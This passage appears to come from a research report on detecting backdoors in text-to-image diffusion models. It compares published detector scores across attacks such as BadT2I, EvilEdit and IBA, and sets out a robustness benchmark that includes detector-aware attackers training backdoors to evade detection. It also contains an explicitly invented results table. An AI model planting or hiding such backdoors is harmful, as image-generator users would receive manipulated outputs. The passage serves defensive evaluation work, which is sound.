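For failed prompts alone to explain DAA-S's fall from 97.54% to 78.3% on IBA, about 40% of the triggered prompts would have to fail. That is possible, though IBA's designers claim a high success rate. But the formula can't produce an AUROC below 50%, so failures alone can't explain FTT's 40.9% or CDA's 5.5%. They also can't explain the BadT2I results, where DAA did better in the test that seems to have kept the failed prompts.

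### How each group made its clean prompts

AUROC measures how well a detector separates triggered prompts from clean ones, so the choice of clean prompts matters as much as the choice of triggered ones. Wang and colleagues kept the subjects the same in both groups by deleting the triggers from triggered prompts to make clean ones. For example, "a photo of tq dog sleeping" became "a photo of dog sleeping".

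Deleting the trigger to make a clean prompt still leaves a difference besides the backdoor, because the triggered prompt contains "tq", a string that ordinary prompts lack. A detector might react to that string even in a model with no backdoor. Deletion is also impossible for IBA, whose trigger is the order of the words. In Wang and colleagues' example, the clean prompt is a rearranged sentence.

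Li and colleagues did not use deletion for any of their attacks. For Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, they sampled 1,000 captions and inserted a trigger into a random half. The two halves contain different captions, but because the split is random, their topics shouldn't differ systematically. Their EvilEdit test doesn't control for topic, because they chose captions about cats for the triggered group only.

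This difference in topic could raise or lower a detector's score. For example, if captions about cats tend to describe simpler scenes, their attention maps might look more or less suspicious than average even without a trigger.

Zhai et al.'s EvilEdit test used the same trigger, base model and caption collection as SET's test, but drew both groups of prompts from captions about cats. NaviT2I's AUROC was 85.5% there and 70.8% in SET's test. Judging by this rough comparison, the mismatch in topic in SET's test may have lowered NaviT2I's score, but its effect on SET's score is unclear. In the NDDL paper, NaviT2I scored 95.5% with DiffusionDB prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its AUROC on the same two-word trigger differed by up to 25 points across the three tests.

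None of these causes explains the whole pattern, and several could act together. To settle the question, one group would need to run the other group's prompts through that group's backdoored models.

### When the cue reverses

Some of the lowest AUROCs in SET's test, such as CDA's 5.5% on IBA, are far below 50%, which means that the detector's cue has reversed. By contrast, CDA found almost no signal on BadT2I in DAA's test, where its AUROC was 50.27%.

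Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a detector flags prompts on only one side of it. If CDA's scores for clean and triggered prompts on IBA followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean prompts would catch fewer than one in 10,000 triggered ones, and catching half of the triggered prompts would require flagging about 99% of the clean ones.

Zhai et al. found and explained a reversal of this kind. They adapted BadAct, a detector for language classifiers that looks for unusual neuron activity, to image generators. Its AUROC was 97.4% on a VillanDiffusion backdoor but 2.0% on BadT2I's invisible-character trigger. Activity was more tightly clustered on the BadT2I prompts than on clean prompts, so a detector looking for outliers rated the triggered prompts as more normal than the clean ones. They saw a milder version when they simply counted active neurons, because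 some triggered prompts raised the count and others lowered it.

A reversed result also distorts averages. UFID's average in SET's test is 45.7%, close to guessing, with results that include 99.9% on VillanDiffusion and 13.7% on IBA. UFID's detection score is very informative for both attacks, but in opposite directions.

NDDL shares this risk with SET because it flags only prompts whose generation is hard to predict. A backdoor that forces every triggered prompt towards one picture could plausibly make generation more predictable than usual, and NDDL would then score triggered prompts as safer than clean ones.

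## What a robustness test should include

Published scores conflict partly because each research group makes its own backdoors and prompts. Wang and colleagues built the DAA collection because they knew of no public one for testing detectors. A shared benchmark could settle some of the disagreements, and BackdoorDM is the most obvious starting point.

### What BackdoorDM standardises

BackdoorDM supplies code and settings for nine attack methods and four defences. A few attacks work on image generators that take no prompt, and their trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. The rest are mostly tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with MS-COCO captions, and include Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, EvilEdit and two personalisation attacks.

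Lin and colleagues sort targets into five types: a fixed image, an added patch, a replaced object, an added style and an added object. They introduce the last type, with one backdoor that adds a zebra to a picture of a dog and another that turns one dog into three. The second backdoor might get past BlackMirror, which compares lists of objects, because "dog" could appear on both lists.

To score the attacks, GPT-4o answers yes-or-no questions about each image. One question is whether the target appears, which gives the success rate. The others are about everything the backdoor should have left unchanged. If a backdoor replaces the dog in "a man holding a dog on the street", these other questions cover the man and the street. The share of them answered "yes" is the preservation rate.

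| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Preservation rate | Time to make one backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | Dog to cat | 96.8% | 5.5% | 5 minutes |
| Rickrolling, style | Black and white | 96.3% | 65.9% | 9 minutes |
| Personalisation, textual inversion | Dog to cat | 88.7% | 30.3% | 39 minutes |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth | Dog to cat | 51.3% | 60.2% | 44 minutes |
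| EvilEdit | Dog to cat | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds |
| BadT2I, object | Dog to cat | 40.3% | 82.2% | 3.9 hours |
| BadT2I, patch | Added patch | 99.6% | 89.7% | 7.0 hours |
| BadT2I, style | Black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% | 8.4 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | not given | not applicable | 29.4 hours |

Sorting a detector's results by preservation rate would show whether it only catches backdoors that change the whole picture. Rickrolling's hidden prompt and EvilEdit both turn a dog into a cat, but the first loses nearly everything else in the prompt and the second keeps most of it.

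An attack's success rate depends on which model judges the images. Lin and colleagues found that EvilEdit succeeded 61.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, but 37.1% when a standard image classifier was. Testers who discard failed attacks would therefore keep quite different prompts depending on the judge.

BackdoorDM does not test detectors on held-out attack families. It gives detection rates for only one defence, TERD, which looks for triggers in the starting noise and classified every input correctly on three attacks. For text-to-image models, it measures how much of the attack remains after a defence. Its settings for T2IShield list 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts, but the results don't include recall or a false-positive rate.

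On all five object-swapping attacks, T2IShield reduced the attack success rate, the preservation rate and the accuracy on clean prompts to zero. Either the repaired models could no longer draw anything users asked for, or something went wrong in the scoring. The defence would have looked perfect if attack success had been the only measure.

BackdoorDM also has no sentence-structure triggers, no planted biases and no test for false alarms on models without a backdoor. Testers could use many of its attacks in a robustness test, but they would have to design the test themselves.

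### Holding out families and fixing the settings

Testers should hold out at least one whole attack family, because a detector that has only learned to recognise the side effects of one attack method can still do well on that method's other triggers.

Tests also need several triggers and targets within each attack family. Wang and colleagues tested TNC-Detect on only one EvilEdit backdoor, in which the phrase "beautiful dog" makes the model generate a zebra instead of a dog. If a detector does badly on a single backdoor, the result doesn't show whether the cause was the attack method, the phrase or the choice of animals. Both of their BadT2I backdoors add a patch, so the results don't show how TNC-Detect handles BadT2I backdoors that swap objects or change the style.

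Developers should fix every setting before they see the test attacks. Li and colleagues assume that someone using SET knows nothing about the attack, and a fair test would put SET's developers in the same position. They would publish their choice of layers, denoising steps and scaling factors before another group supplied the attacks. SET's average AUROC fell by at least 17 points whenever its developers changed a setting, so this precaution could greatly affect the test's result.

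Developers can still use known attacks to choose settings that transfer well. With four known attack families, for example, they can build the detector on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each family has been held out once. They then keep the settings that did best on the held-out families. They run the final test on a fifth family that they did not use in any earlier step.

The threshold should come from clean prompts that the developers didn't use for training. Li and colleagues set NDDL's threshold using separate validation prompts. A network usually predicts its training examples slightly better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training examples would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

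### Clean prompts that make the test fair

Testers can match clean and triggered prompts in topic and length by writing several versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | What a flag would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | "a photo of tq dog sleeping" | A correct detection |
| Matched clean | "a photo of dog sleeping" | An ordinary false alarm |
| Look-alike | "a photo of vk dog sleeping" | The detector reacts to any odd string |

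Look-alikes are clean prompts that resemble triggered ones. For the trigger "beautiful cat", a look-alike could contain "beautiful horse". For an invisible-character trigger, it could contain a different invisible character, such as the one that joins the parts of some emoji. For IBA, it could be a sentence with almost the same structure as the trigger.

Testers have to check the generated images before they count a prompt that resembles the trigger as clean. BadT2I's object swap also worked on words with similar meanings, and "pretty cat" might activate a backdoor meant for "beautiful cat". If the backdoor's target appears in the image, the prompt is an unplanned trigger and the detector is right to flag it.

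Another useful check is to run the triggered prompts through an unmodified copy of the base model. That copy has no backdoor for the trigger to activate, so the detector should flag these prompts about as often as their matched clean versions. If it flags them much more often, it is reacting to the wording rather than the backdoor.

Running the detector on the unmodified copy also measures its false-positive rate on a safe model, which many users may have. This rate may differ from the rate on a backdoored model.

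### Other prompts, other models and informed attackers

Testers should calibrate the detector on one source of prompts, such as photo captions, and test it on another, such as prompts that people typed into an image generator. This would expose a threshold that only suits the first source. Testers should report results with the original threshold and again after recalibrating it on clean prompts from the new source. If recalibration solves the problem, a defender can recalibrate too.

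The same two results are useful when the base model changes, because the change may also weaken the attack. When Lin and colleagues moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0, the success rate of BadT2I's object swap fell from 40.3% to 8.3%, and that of the DreamBooth attack fell from 51.3% to 4.4%. Rickrolling's style attack stayed near 96%. Testers who counted every triggered prompt could mistake a weaker attack for a worse detector. A weaker attack also takes more prompts to test. Collecting 200 successful BadT2I object swaps would take about 500 attempts on version 1.5 and about 2,400 on version 2.0.

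The test also needs an attacker who knows how the detector works and trains the backdoor to avoid a suspicious score. Testers should try several strengths of this training and measure

undetected success = a(1 − r),

where a is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor works and r is the detector's recall on those prompts. Suppose that a backdoor originally works 90% of the time and the detector catches 95% of its successes. Only 4.5% of triggered prompts then produce the target undetected. If the modified backdoor works 60% of the time but the detector catches only half of its successes, the figure rises to 30%. The attacker is much better off, even though the backdoor works less often.

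### False alarms when triggers are rare

In its main test, BlackMirror had an average recall of 95.42% and an average false-positive rate of 15.09%. Suppose that a service screens a million prompts with these rates and that one prompt in 1,000 is triggered:

- BlackMirror correctly flags 95.42% of the 1,000 triggered prompts, or about 954.
- It also flags 15.09% of the 999,000 clean prompts, or about 150,700.
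- Its precision is 954 / (954 + 150,700), or about 0.6%.

Someone reviewing the flags would have to read about 159 prompts to find one trigger.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. Triggers could be much more common if an attacker spread them through a popular prompt-writing tool, or absent for months if nobody used the backdoor. The table keeps recall at 95.42% and shows how precision changes with the other two rates.

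| Share of prompts with a trigger | Precision at 15.09% false positives | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 9% | 49% |

If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, the false-positive rate must be about 0.1% or lower for at least half of the flags to be correct. A less accurate detector could still be useful as a first filter if a slower check then examines the prompts it flags.

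Small tests can't confirm a rate as low as 0.1%. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 prompts, this chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 clean prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n prompts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

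Li and colleagues report no false alarms for BlackMirror on the personalisation attack, but they seem to have used only 27 clean prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 10.5%. On BadT2I's object swap, BlackMirror appears to have raised 4 false alarms out of 28, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 33%.

### A worked design

The following design starts from the DAA collection, which has five attack families with six backdoors each, planted in 30 copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The design varies the backdoors more within each family. For example, two of the design's BadT2I backdoors swap an object, two add a patch and two impose a style, and they don't all use the same invisible character.

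The test has five rounds, each holding out a different attack family. In each round, developers build the detector with four of the six backdoors from each of the other four families, 16 in total. The other eight backdoors from these families test whether it detects new triggers and targets, and the six from the held-out family test whether it detects a new attack method.

| Model | Prompts | Purpose |
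|---|---|---|
| Each of the 30 backdoored copies | 1,000 clean | Set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Each of the 30 backdoored copies | 200 triggered, all with successful attacks | Measure recall |
| Each of the 30 backdoored copies | 200 matched clean | Measure the false-positive rate |
| Each of the 30 backdoored copies | 100 look-alikes | Check whether similar wording causes false alarms |
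| One unmodified copy | 1,000 clean | Set its threshold |
| One unmodified copy | The same 6,000 triggered and 6,000 matched clean prompts | Check whether the detector needs a backdoor to react |

This makes 58,000 prompts. Testers should also report how many triggered prompts they discarded because the attack failed.

The results might look like this invented table, in which every percentage is a share of prompts flagged:

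| Family | Triggered, known family | Triggered, held-out family | Triggered, worst held-out backdoor | Matched clean | Look-alikes | Triggered, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97% | 94% | 88% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 95% | 90% | 81% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| EvilEdit | 62% | 41% | 18% | 1% | 14% | 2% |
| IBA | 70% | 35% | 12% | 1% | 9% | 28% |
| BadT2I | 48% | 22% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
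| Average | 74% | 56% | 41% | 1% | 6% | 7% |

Recall averages 56% across held-out families but is only 22% for BadT2I backdoors, so testers should report the worst family beside the average. Published averages can hide gaps of this size. BlackMirror averaged 90.06% recall across one set of targets but only 52% on the motorbike swap in that set.

On IBA, the detector flags 35% of triggered prompts, but it also flags 28% of the same prompts in a model without a backdoor, so most of its apparent success comes from the wording of the prompts. On EvilEdit, it flags 14% of look-alike prompts, so users who type similar phrases would get many false alarms.

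Recall on a new family is also less certain than the number of prompts suggests, because detection results tend to be similar for prompts that share a backdoor. If the six EvilEdit backdoors had recalls of 70%, 58%, 44%, 32%, 24% and 18%, the average would be 41%, with a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% to 62%. Wrongly treating all 1,200 triggered prompts as independent would give a standard error of only 1.4 points.

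### What the test costs and what to keep

Making the 30 backdoors would take about 220 hours on one graphics card, including about 176 for VillanDiffusion, based on the times that Lin and colleagues report. They give no time for IBA, but in the DAA collection it trains the text encoder for six times as many rounds as Rickrolling, so half an hour per backdoor is a reasonable guess.

Screening the 58,000 prompts would take about 7 hours with DAA-S, 51 with FTT, 410 with BlackMirror and 760 with UFID. These estimates use each detector's published time per prompt, measured on different hardware, and exclude the time needed to find successful attacks. The five rounds need not take five times as long, since developers can often save the measurements from each prompt and reuse them.

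Testers who generated fewer images per prompt to save time would be testing a worse detector. When Li and colleagues reduced BlackMirror's second stage from five images to one, its false-positive rate on VillanDiffusion rose from 28.12% to 56.25%.

A better way to reduce the work is to use fewer prompts per backdoor. In the EvilEdit example, cutting the triggered prompts from 200 to 50 per backdoor would raise the standard error from about 8.2 to only 8.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between backdoors. Doubling the number of backdoors to 12 would instead lower it to about 5.8 points, and each extra EvilEdit backdoor takes only 17 seconds to make.

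A group with little money could also replace VillanDiffusion with the textual inversion attack, which takes 39 minutes per backdoor. It could make six backdoors each for Rickrolling, EvilEdit, IBA and textual inversion, plus one BadT2I patch backdoor and one BadT2I style backdoor kept only for testing. This would take about 23 hours, roughly a tenth of the time needed for the full set. Without VillanDiffusion, the smaller set would have no fixed-image attack, but Rickrolling's hidden prompts also replace the whole scene.

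For a slow detector, the group could set the threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, using 200 clean prompts per model instead of 1,000. It could then test each backdoor with 50 triggered prompts, 50 matched clean prompts and 25 look-alikes, and run the same check on an unmodified model. The whole test would need 11,250 prompts, which BlackMirror could screen in about 80 hours.

The second base model is the most reasonable part to drop, as long as the group claims nothing about other models. Holding out families and fixing the settings in advance require almost nothing extra, and the unmodified model needs no training. The group can base its informed attacker on EvilEdit, because each version is quick to plant. But it can't claim a false-positive rate below 0.1% without testing about 3,000 clean prompts, which would take about 20 minutes with DAA-S, 21 hours with BlackMirror and 39 hours with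 UFID.
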